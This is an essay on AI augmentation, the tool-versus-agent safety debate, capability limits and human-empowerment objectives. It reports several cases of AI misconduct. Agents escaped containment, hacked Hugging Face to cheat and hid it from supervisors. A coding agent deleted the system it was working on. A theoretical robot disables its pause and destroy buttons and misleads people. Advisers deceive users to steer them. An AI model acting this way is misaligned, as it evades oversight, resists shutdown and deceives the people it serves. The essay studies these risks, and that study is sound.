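Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that a machine that replaces one worker's skill can open a job to many others. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Now that phones give directions, anyone who can drive can compete with taxi drivers.

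Their model splits a job into a task that needs a rare skill and a task that anyone can do. Suppose one driver in three knows the streets and produces $100 a shift, while the other two earn $60 elsewhere. AI then takes over the navigation, so all three can spend the whole shift driving. Each would produce $200, twice what the trained driver did before, but dividing the job between person and machine wastes a quarter of that, leaving $150. If the AI costs 40% of the $150 and firms compete hard for drivers, each driver gets the remaining $90. The trained driver loses up to $10, the other two gain $30 each, and total pay rises from at most $220 to $270.

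The result depends heavily on the price of the AI. A seller with no competitors could charge 60%, leaving each driver $60. The untrained drivers would then gain nothing, and the trained driver would lose up to $40. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies might capture the gains.

American taxi figures fit the hopeful version fairly well. In the notes to their paper, Acemoglu and colleagues count 288,971 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,371 in 2018. Average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Multiplying employment by relative earnings suggests that drivers' combined pay more than doubled relative to the average wage. The main text puts the rise in employment at only about 60%, which would mean combined pay rose by about 31%. Established drivers lost, and a larger number of newcomers found work they evidently preferred to their alternatives.

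But the newcomers depend on machines not yet being able to drive cheaply. Self-driving taxis are now spreading through American cities, and once a machine can both drive and navigate, there will be no driving job left to open to newcomers.

Agrawal and colleagues also point out that augmentation can increase inequality. Personal computers, which descend partly from Engelbart's work, mostly helped educated people who were already well paid, while clerks and bookkeepers lost work. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports augmentation on the grounds that it will make incomes more equal.

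### Larger gains, if anyone shares them

Supporters of full automation can argue that it would produce so much wealth that everybody could have more, with or without a job. Brynjolfsson accepts that this is possible in principle, but he worries that people who are no longer needed would be in a weak position if the owners of the technology decided to stop sharing that wealth. Economists similarly promised that the winners from free trade would compensate the losers, but that mostly didn't happen.

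He also doubts that automation creates as much wealth as augmentation. If somebody had automated every job in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and bloodletting, but no modern medicine. This argument applies to machines that only copy existing tasks, but not to AGI, which would by definition also be able to invent things. The case against full automation therefore depends mainly on who would control the wealth.

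### What the evidence from 2026 can settle

Replacement has been slower than many people predicted. In a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese translation, Acemoglu writes that most firms have not seen large productivity gains from AI, and that hospitals need more radiologists than before. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

Acemoglu repeats his 2024 estimate that AI will replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He assumed that AI could automate about 20% of work by the end of the decade, and that firms would automate about a quarter of that. He concedes that models have since improved much faster than he expected. The 20% now looks too low, given what agents can already do. The second assumption concerns how quickly firms reorganise, which better models don't necessarily change.

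We can't tell from any of this whether Brynjolfsson or his critics are right. Employment can hold steady while firms replace experts with cheaper staff, and the garage example shows that wages can fall before anybody loses a job. A proper test would track the pay of experienced and inexperienced workers separately after their employers adopt AI. Acemoglu and colleagues have no such figures even for one of their favourite examples, an assistant for electricians and engineers that reportedly halved the time needed to write maintenance reports.

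### Whether anyone can steer

Governments can speed up the adoption of a technology. After a 2009 law introduced payments for US hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. It is harder for governments to influence how employers use a technology. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers with an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities through their work. They guess that the two rely on much the same technology. The cleaners' employer could turn its assistant into a monitoring system, and the researchers admit that they can't say which use will be more profitable.

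A public buyer can at least specify in the contract how AI will be used. A school system could pay for software that shows teachers which pupils are stuck, require that teachers be free to ignore its advice, and renew the contract only if the pupils learn more. Such contracts would cover a small part of the economy, but they would not require anyone to predict the direction of AI as a whole.

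## Whether AI that only advises is safer

A school that lets its teachers ignore the software's advice keeps a person in charge of each decision. Some researchers have proposed the same arrangement to protect against a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people intended. However clever such a system is, it does no harm until somebody or something carries out its plans. If it can only provide information, a person has to carry them out, and can refuse. Leaving action to people should therefore close off one of the main routes to catastrophe.

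The argument assumes that the person can recognise a harmful plan and will turn it down. Most of the replies attack that assumption.

### Google Maps and the last step

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known version of the argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason for the program to trick anyone, because it has no goal that a trick would serve.

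In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then shows A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well, while an agent carries A out. Programmers who can separate the two steps can leave out the instruction to act. He thought they could do this with nearly all existing software, and that people should expect AGI to work the same way.

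Suppose a hospital asks an AI for the quickest way to shorten its waiting list, and the highest-scoring plan is to stop admitting the sickest patients. An agent would start turning them away, while a tool would show the plan to a manager, who would see the problem and rephrase the request.

Karnofsky also answered three objections. Some people argued that AGI would come from a self-improving program, which would have to be an agent. He replied that people could run the improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. Others said that collecting data is a kind of action, and he answered that a tool could take its data as fixed and recommend that people collect more. The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. In that case, he thought, the world would need security measures to stop them more than theories about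 how to make agents friendly.

### Checking a plan that nobody could have written

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the following month that explaining a plan is much harder than it sounds. If someone asks a chess program why it moved a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can tell from reading it whether the protein will fold as predicted. The hospital manager could reject the bad plan only because it was short and used familiar ideas.

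Programmers could tell the system to prefer plans that people understand. Yudkowsky objected that the system would then search for whatever produces a particular reaction in the reader. If it scored its reports by how well things turned out, for example, it might tell the user something false because believing it would lead them to do what the system rated best. He concluded that building a safe adviser takes much the same skills as building a safe agent.

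The danger of relying on an AI's advice depends on the task, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians could check Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without trusting the model. A driver who tries a bad route loses ten minutes, and a laboratory can make a protein that an AI has designed and test it. But a government can't try out a ten-year plan for reforming its country's banks before adopting it.

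Even when people can check each piece of advice, they may miss the harm that many pieces do together. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, points out that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its advice changes the traffic. A standard example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes

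2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Then an app tells everyone about a side street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time to drive. Whatever the others do, each driver is better off using both narrow roads, so all of them do, and the trip now takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

Anyone who goes back to a wide road takes 85 minutes. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox. Every driver lost 15 minutes, even though each got sound advice and was free to refuse it.

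### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes another gap. Someone who asks a tool for the best plan wants the plan to make good use of all their resources, and the most powerful of these may be the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent along the way, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

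Armstrong's argument requires only a program that ranks plans by how well they would succeed, although his title describes tools as having wishes. One commenter objected that a tool instructed to make a million paperclips and then stop would not need an agent that never stops. Another replied that making a tool stop after one suggestion does not limit what it suggests.

A person could still refuse, but in practice people have mostly agreed, without being tricked. Someone who asks a chat model how to keep a customer database tidy may well get a script that runs every night, or advice to set up an agent. They will probably take the advice because it is good.

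### Why agents outcompete tools

Gwern predicted that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is commercial. Customers usually want the job done and accept advice only as a substitute. Even excellent advice about a share price is useless to a person if the price will change within microseconds. A person who approves every step also becomes the slowest part of the process, just as Licklider's own thinking would have limited how much time a computer could save him. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), likewise predicts that tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks across the economy, and that the pressure to automate them will grow.

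Gwern's second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to look at. If one of 1,024 revisions broke a program, a programmer who chooses each test after seeing the last result can find it in ten tests, since each test halves the number of revisions left to check. A programmer who had to choose every test in advance could need 1,023. Karnofsky's tool has the same handicap as this second programmer, because it takes its data as given. Gwern lists many choices of this kind that help AI systems, including which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run next. He adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so one that has learned when to refrain should do at least as well as any tool.

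But most of the choices on that list are harmless. A model that thinks for ten minutes instead of one changes nothing outside the computer it runs on. An adviser could also find the faulty revision in ten tests by recommending each test for the programmer to run. This would be slower, but it would require no autonomy. So the argument about intelligence is strong against a tool that can't choose anything, but much weaker against one that can think for as long as it needs and ask people for more data. The main remaining objection to the second kind is commercial, because waiting for people makes it slower.

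### What the spread of agents shows

Gwern's commercial forecast has come true. In 2023, commenters on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* gave Karnofsky some credit for foreseeing systems like ChatGPT, but thought Gwern's forecast was proving more accurate because developers were quickly turning chatbots into agents. Since 2025, agents have become common commercial products, and many act for hours without asking anyone for approval.

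The evidence about intelligence is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index of capability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's own figures fit this. They show how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. As thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them, GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, so nearly all of the progress in between came from later training. (Prediction has improved again since GPT-5.3.)

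This supports Gwern's view that training on results makes models much more capable, but it doesn't show that models have to act in the world. A reasoning model that solves a physics problem and prints the solution is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, however it learned to solve it.

The success of agents also doesn't show that they are safe, and some of the incidents so far support Karnofsky. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise that year. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. A model that could only show text to a person would have needed somebody to carry out the attack. In a smaller case, which *AI 157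 Burn the Boats* quotes from a news report, a company's coding agent decided it was best to delete the system it was working on and rebuild it. If the agent could only have suggested this, an engineer could have said no.

Harm from bad advice is harder to count because the person who followed the advice usually gets the blame. The incidents show that agents can cause damage by themselves, but not how much damage people would do by following an equally capable adviser's recommendations.

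### Three later designs

Since Karnofsky wrote, other researchers have tried to be more precise about what developers should restrict.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes limiting the scope of each AI system. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, a limited budget and a deadline. One might design a bridge, another might check the design for faults, and others might develop new services. Together they could do whatever an AGI could do, but no single system would pursue a long-term goal of its own. A service could take actions as long as they were part of its task.

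Companies have adopted part of this approach. They often split a large job among agents with narrow assignments, but the agents tend to be copies of one general model with different instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a specific assignment, and they used whatever means they could find to complete it. A narrow task therefore protects people only if the system also lacks the access and the general ability to do much else.

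In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, who have goals, so the models can imitate someone with goals. Gwern thought the danger of agents emerging inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 imitated agents after learning only to predict text. If a Scientist AI read "I need more money", it would try to explain why someone wrote it rather than continue in the writer's voice.

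Bengio and his colleagues would use the system for research and as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would do harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. The threshold would have to be extremely low. If an agent took a million actions a day and each carried a one-in-a-million risk, it would do harm about once a day on average. So far, the work is mostly theory. In an earlier paper, Bengio's team tested such guardrails in a toy world where an agent pulls levers, some of which may explode. Nobody has shown that a Scientist AI could keep up with models trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that a company could fall far behind if it gave up that training.

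In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a way to prevent anyone from building AGI. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk. He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but would allow those that have only two of these properties. For example, a self-driving car acts by itself and drives well but can't do anything else, and a chat assistant can be both general and highly intelligent if it waits for a person to tell it what to do. Aguirre would enforce this rule by capping the computing power that developers use to train and run a model, and by making them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

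Aguirre's proposal suits advocates of augmentation better than the other two do, since it protects powerful general tools and targets the machines most likely to replace people entirely. But autonomy is easy to add. A competent programmer with a very capable general adviser can turn it into an agent in an afternoon by connecting it to a web browser and running it in a loop.

A cap on computing power would limit how capable the adviser could be, but the limit would weaken as training became more efficient. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the cap could do what once took about nine times as much computing. Regulators would have to cut the cap by about two-thirds every year to keep capability at the same level.

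### What an adviser can still do

Even if developers managed to build a powerful adviser that never acts, people could still use its advice to do harm deliberately. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), by Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, discusses critical flaws that AI systems had recently found in the internet's core infrastructure. A list of such flaws is only information, but maintainers can use it to repair the software and criminals can use it to break in. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, who was writing about harm that nobody intends. But an adviser that makes everybody more capable also makes criminals more capable, and leaving all the actions to people doesn't protect against that.

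An adviser also affects the world by changing what people believe. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured this by having nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results don't show that an ordinary assistant would try to manipulate its users. But developers train assistants partly on which answers people like, which could reward convincing answers over correct ones. Gwern cites Armstrong's related worry that a summary of a plan may leave out the important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive way.

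The most ordinary danger is that approval becomes a formality. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who reviews 200 a day will see about one harmful request in a five-day week. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool, and saw signs that operational pressure was slowly leading American drone operators to approve decisions without scrutiny. The problem gets worse if supervisors also lose the skill to notice mistakes.

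Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, give some support to Gwern's expectation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble. That may well be a better use of their attention, but it means a person no longer decides on each action before it happens. A compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action would be hard to undo, so that the person gets few enough requests to think about each one.

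### Banning superintelligence

By the autumn of 2026, politicians and AI companies were debating how capable AI should be, as well as what it should be free to do. Newton (2026) reported in October, in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, that a limit on how smart a language model can be was a main topic of conversation at an annual conference of AI executives, officials and campaigners.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill in September. It would ban developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also ban AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls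 for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, Sanders's office also includes systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. He considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

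The bill's main definition is based on what a system can do, regardless of its autonomy. Narrow tools such as Go programs, the font tool and the software that marks polyps would stay legal, as would a simple agent that sorts email. But the bill would ban an adviser with broad human-level ability even if it only printed text, and today's best chat assistants may already qualify. It would therefore rule out some of the most useful tools for augmentation. Its sponsors have a reason for going this far, because a programmer can turn such an adviser into an agent in an afternoon, which surely counts as modifying it "easily".

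### Limits that rise with human ability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a more flexible plan on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree under the plan on how far AI may exceed people, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it.

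Like the bill, Altman and Brockman's proposal limits capability, so it would permit both tools and agents below the threshold and neither above it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason from the essay, which is that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This concern also applies to AI that only advises, since people can't usefully approve a plan they can't understand.

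They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

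Thezvi notes that comparing different companies' models is awkward because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the log probabilities sum to −200 for both. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring the loss per character would fix this problem.

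A more serious problem for the dispute about tools is that companies measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, so an adviser and an agent built from the same base model get exactly the same score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, brought up this stage of training in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss alone could speed up the shift from tools to agents, because a company at the limit would have to improve its models through reinforcement learning, which helped turn chatbots into agents.

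In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These measures don't ban any augmentation tools, though they will delay some. The waiting period applies only to using AI to build more AI, where people could lose control without anyone noticing at first.

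Altman and Brockman's proposal is unusual in making the permitted level of AI depend on how capable people are. Whoever writes such a limit will have to decide whether to test people with or without AI. Suppose AI may score up to 20 points more than people, who score 70 alone and 84 with AI. The limit is then 90 if people are tested alone and 104 if they are tested with AI. In the second case, every better model would raise people's scores and so raise its own limit. Testing people alone avoids this, and would give AI companies a commercial reason to build tools that leave users more capable when working without them.

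## Training AI to widen people's options

Altman and Brockman want AI to "maximize human empowerment", but developers can't train a model to do that until someone defines empowerment in a way they can measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a measure in 2005: how much an actor's choices can affect its future situation. They wanted to give artificial agents a motive that did not depend on any particular task. Later researchers calculated this measure for the person an AI system is helping, so that the system could be useful without knowing what the person wanted.

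### Counting reachable rooms

The definition is

E(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′ | s)

where s is the person's present situation, Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions they could take, and S′ is the situation they end up in. I stands for mutual information, which is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty, measured in bits:

I(Aⁿ; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | Aⁿ, s)

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about where the person will end up. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the observer learns which actions the person took. "Max" means that the calculation uses the way of choosing actions that makes the difference between the two terms largest, so the result is a score for the person's situation, not a prediction of what they will do.

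If the result of every action is certain, the second term is zero, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of situations the person can reach. Suppose someone can reach four rooms of a building in n moves. Their empowerment is log₂4 = 2 bits. If an assistant unlocks a door that lets them reach four more rooms, it rises to log₂8 = 3 bits. By this measure the assistant has helped, even if the person never uses the door.

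Unreliable controls reduce the score. In a lift with four buttons and faulty wiring, buttons 1 and 2 might both go to floor 1 or 2 at random, and buttons 3 and 4 to floor 3 or 4. The person can still reach all four floors but controls only which pair they get, so their score is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. People seem to notice such differences. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites experiments in which people found low empowerment frustrating and performed better when it was high.

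### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant is usually built to infer what a person wants from their behaviour and then help them get it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed raising the person's empowerment instead. They imagine a robot that controls four doors and a person heading for door C. A robot that wrongly infers that the person wants door B opens only B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

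They tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. These are the results when the person started in the centre, with the steps averaged over successful attempts:

| Assistant's method | Person reached goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
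| Infer the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximise empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the person's goal failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave the assistant no further clues. Maximising empowerment avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps as inference with a good guess. If an assistant can ask where the person is going, it should usually do that.

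Du and colleagues also had 20 people play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed 17% of the time with a copilot trained only to land successfully, and 33% with one that also got a small reward for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow for a live game, so the researchers instead measured how widely ten random simulated flights spread out. When they gave this reward too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a spacecraft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

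In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) found that that substitute did worse than moving at random on harder problems with more blocks on the grid. Their own assistant learns to predict later situations both with and without knowing the person's latest action. It earns a reward when knowing the action improves the prediction, because that suggests the action mattered. They call the total of these rewards "effective empowerment", and calculate it from how the person actually behaves rather than from the best possible way of choosing actions.

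The new assistant played the cooking game *Overcooked* with a model that imitated a human player. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for random moves, 39 for an assistant that inferred the player's aims, and 5 for Du's method. It also scored highest in two other kitchens. But the assistant that inferred aims was a weak baseline, since it didn't clearly beat random moves in any kitchen. The tests also involved no real people.

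Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, more effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average. One assumption is that people's aims are spread evenly over every possible situation, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone with one particular aim. The measure also depends on how people actually behave, so someone who always goes to the kitchen scores zero bits, however many doors are open, because an observer learns nothing from their choice.

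### A coding assistant that stops early

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI assistant and then have to fix the part it got wrong. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained language models to stop before they have to guess. Their method uses a language model to estimate how predictable each piece of text in a finished program is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold.

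Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The idea is that people give up little control when a machine writes text anyone could have predicted.

With a threshold of about 80%, this training nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate compared with ordinary training on the same programs. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people, using a much looser threshold of about 6% that people had preferred in a pilot. In the study, 78% of participants preferred the new assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted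 from the new assistant.

The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, while the untrained model made 333, so people accepted fewer suggestions from the new assistant in total (about 17 compared with 21). Its suggestions were also about half as long. Participants may just have liked getting fewer and shorter suggestions. Even that is useful to know, because a company that rewarded its model for the amount of code it wrote would probably build an assistant that made more and longer ones.

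The study compared what people preferred and accepted. It did not test what they could do afterwards without help, which matters most for beginners. Ellis and colleagues warn that somebody could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead of the user's, which would make it seek power.

### Adding up power across a population

All these experiments had one person to help. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and its successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the authors propose a measure for whole populations. They count goals a person could attain, rather than situations their actions could produce. For each possible goal g, the machine estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power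 is then

power = log₂(sum of C(g)² over all goals)

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with four goals and a 50% chance of reaching whichever one they pick has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

When Heitzig and Potham combine people's power into one measure, they give the most weight to whoever has the least. When every goal is certain, their rule amounts to minimizing the sum of 1 divided by each person's number of options. If two people have four rooms each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Taking one room from the first person is acceptable only if the second ends up with at least seven, since 1/3 + 1/7 is about 0.48. Taking two rooms from the first person is never acceptable, because their share alone would be 1/2, which is already the original sum. The rule is fairly protective, but a machine following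 it would still take one room from one person to give the other three more.

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid world with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. They have not yet shown that this works with real people or large populations. Most of their conclusions about how a machine with this objective would behave come from mathematical analysis of simple cases.

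Some of those conclusions are attractive. The machine would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and it wouldn't offer more options than a person could handle. But the limit on options is weaker than it sounds. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, if someone picks the right one of two options 95% of the time, the machine should offer them 18. They would get the one they wanted only about 53% of the time. The 18 options still score higher, because 18 × 0.53² is about 5, while 2 × 0.95² is 1.8. Most people who wanted a particular thing would surely prefer to choose from two.

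Other predictions are worrying. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button, because people lose its help if they destroy it. If it considered its help valuable enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help them reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when doing so increases total human power. But the robot acts on its own estimate of that total, and people most need a pause button when the estimate is wrong.

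### When more options are worse

People may want things that close off some of their options, such as a house, a job or a child. Myers and colleagues point out that an assistant should not discourage a couple from having a child just because they could then take fewer kinds of holiday. The hovering copilot had a similar fault, since it kept the player's options open when the player wanted to land.

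More options can also be dangerous. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it predicts they almost certainly won't, so the person's safety would depend on that prediction.

The score also depends on how far ahead the designer looks. Someone who trains as a nurse for three years has fewer free evenings during that time but more job options afterward. An assistant would discourage the training if n covered a month but might encourage it if n covered a decade.

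The designer's description of the situation matters just as much. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explains that a designer chooses which parts of the situation count. Suppose the description of the building includes its light switches as well as the person's location. Unlocking the four extra rooms still adds 1 bit, but repairing two broken switches adds 2 bits, so the assistant would repair the switches and leave the door locked.

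Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose controls that affect many irrelevant things over controls that would let the person reach every goal they might have. They also show that a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens isn't a safe substitute for empowerment. If somebody rewired a lift so that each button reliably took people to the wrong floor, an observer who knew the wiring could still work out where each passenger wanted to go, but nobody would get there.

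Their results favour measures based on whether people attain their goals, such as the one Heitzig and Potham use. But such a measure requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, and either may be wrong. If a robot assumes that someone will notice an unlocked door and they don't, it counts four rooms they will never enter among their options. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a model of people that is convenient but inaccurate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective on its own.

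### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A chatbot can also affect what people believe and want, which is hard to represent as rooms and doors. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They did not calculate E(s). They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered in this sense. The study also leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over whole institutions.

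To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test with only four levels. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than the harm itself, because a transcript rarely shows a user's values.

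An Anthropic paper found severe potential to distort someone's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). In some of these, Claude confirmed people's beliefs in elaborate plots against them. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for severe potential to distort actions, which includes people handing over many personal decisions to the AI. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

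The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. About 0.048% of all conversations showed someone adopting a false belief, and 0.018% showed someone taking an action that didn't fit their values. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may not return to tell Claude.

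About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. This means Ellis and colleagues tested their assistant on the kind of work where this problem is rarest.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that year, but they can't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users left ratings. Anthropic makes Claude and employed two of the study's four authors, so studies by outsiders would help. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies with the same privacy tool.

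The ratings are a problem for anyone who trains models on user approval. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were lower than average only when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that people had already acted or made value judgments against their own values.

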